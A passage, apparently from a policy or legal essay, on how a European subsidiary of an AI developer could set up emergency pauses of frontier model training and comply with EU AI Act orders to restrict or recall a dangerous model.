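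The better arrangement would depend on what the subsidiary does. Email, file storage and ordinary cloud computing rarely need an emergency stop, so strongly protecting them against foreign orders adds little safety risk. Training a frontier model provides no essential service, and the subsidiary can usually save its work and resume later, so it is hard to see why a board should be able to continue a training run while it disputes a serious warning. A model that already serves hospitals is a harder case, because either stopping it or leaving it on could injure people.

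A European subsidiary could agree to pause training of frontier models immediately if its parent or a host-state regulator issued a warning. It would then have a fixed period to review the evidence. Its directors would keep the right to resume training if the warning proved unfounded, unless the parent passed a binding resolution. Essential services could keep running for a few days on an older model without the suspected fault.

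The host state would also need its own way to stop a dangerous model. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A subsidiary that had made itself independent of the US government would still have to obey such an order, so US officials with convincing evidence could give it to the Commission as well as to the parent. To save time, the parent could give the Commission the subsidiary's emergency contacts and the location of every copy of the weights before any order arrives.
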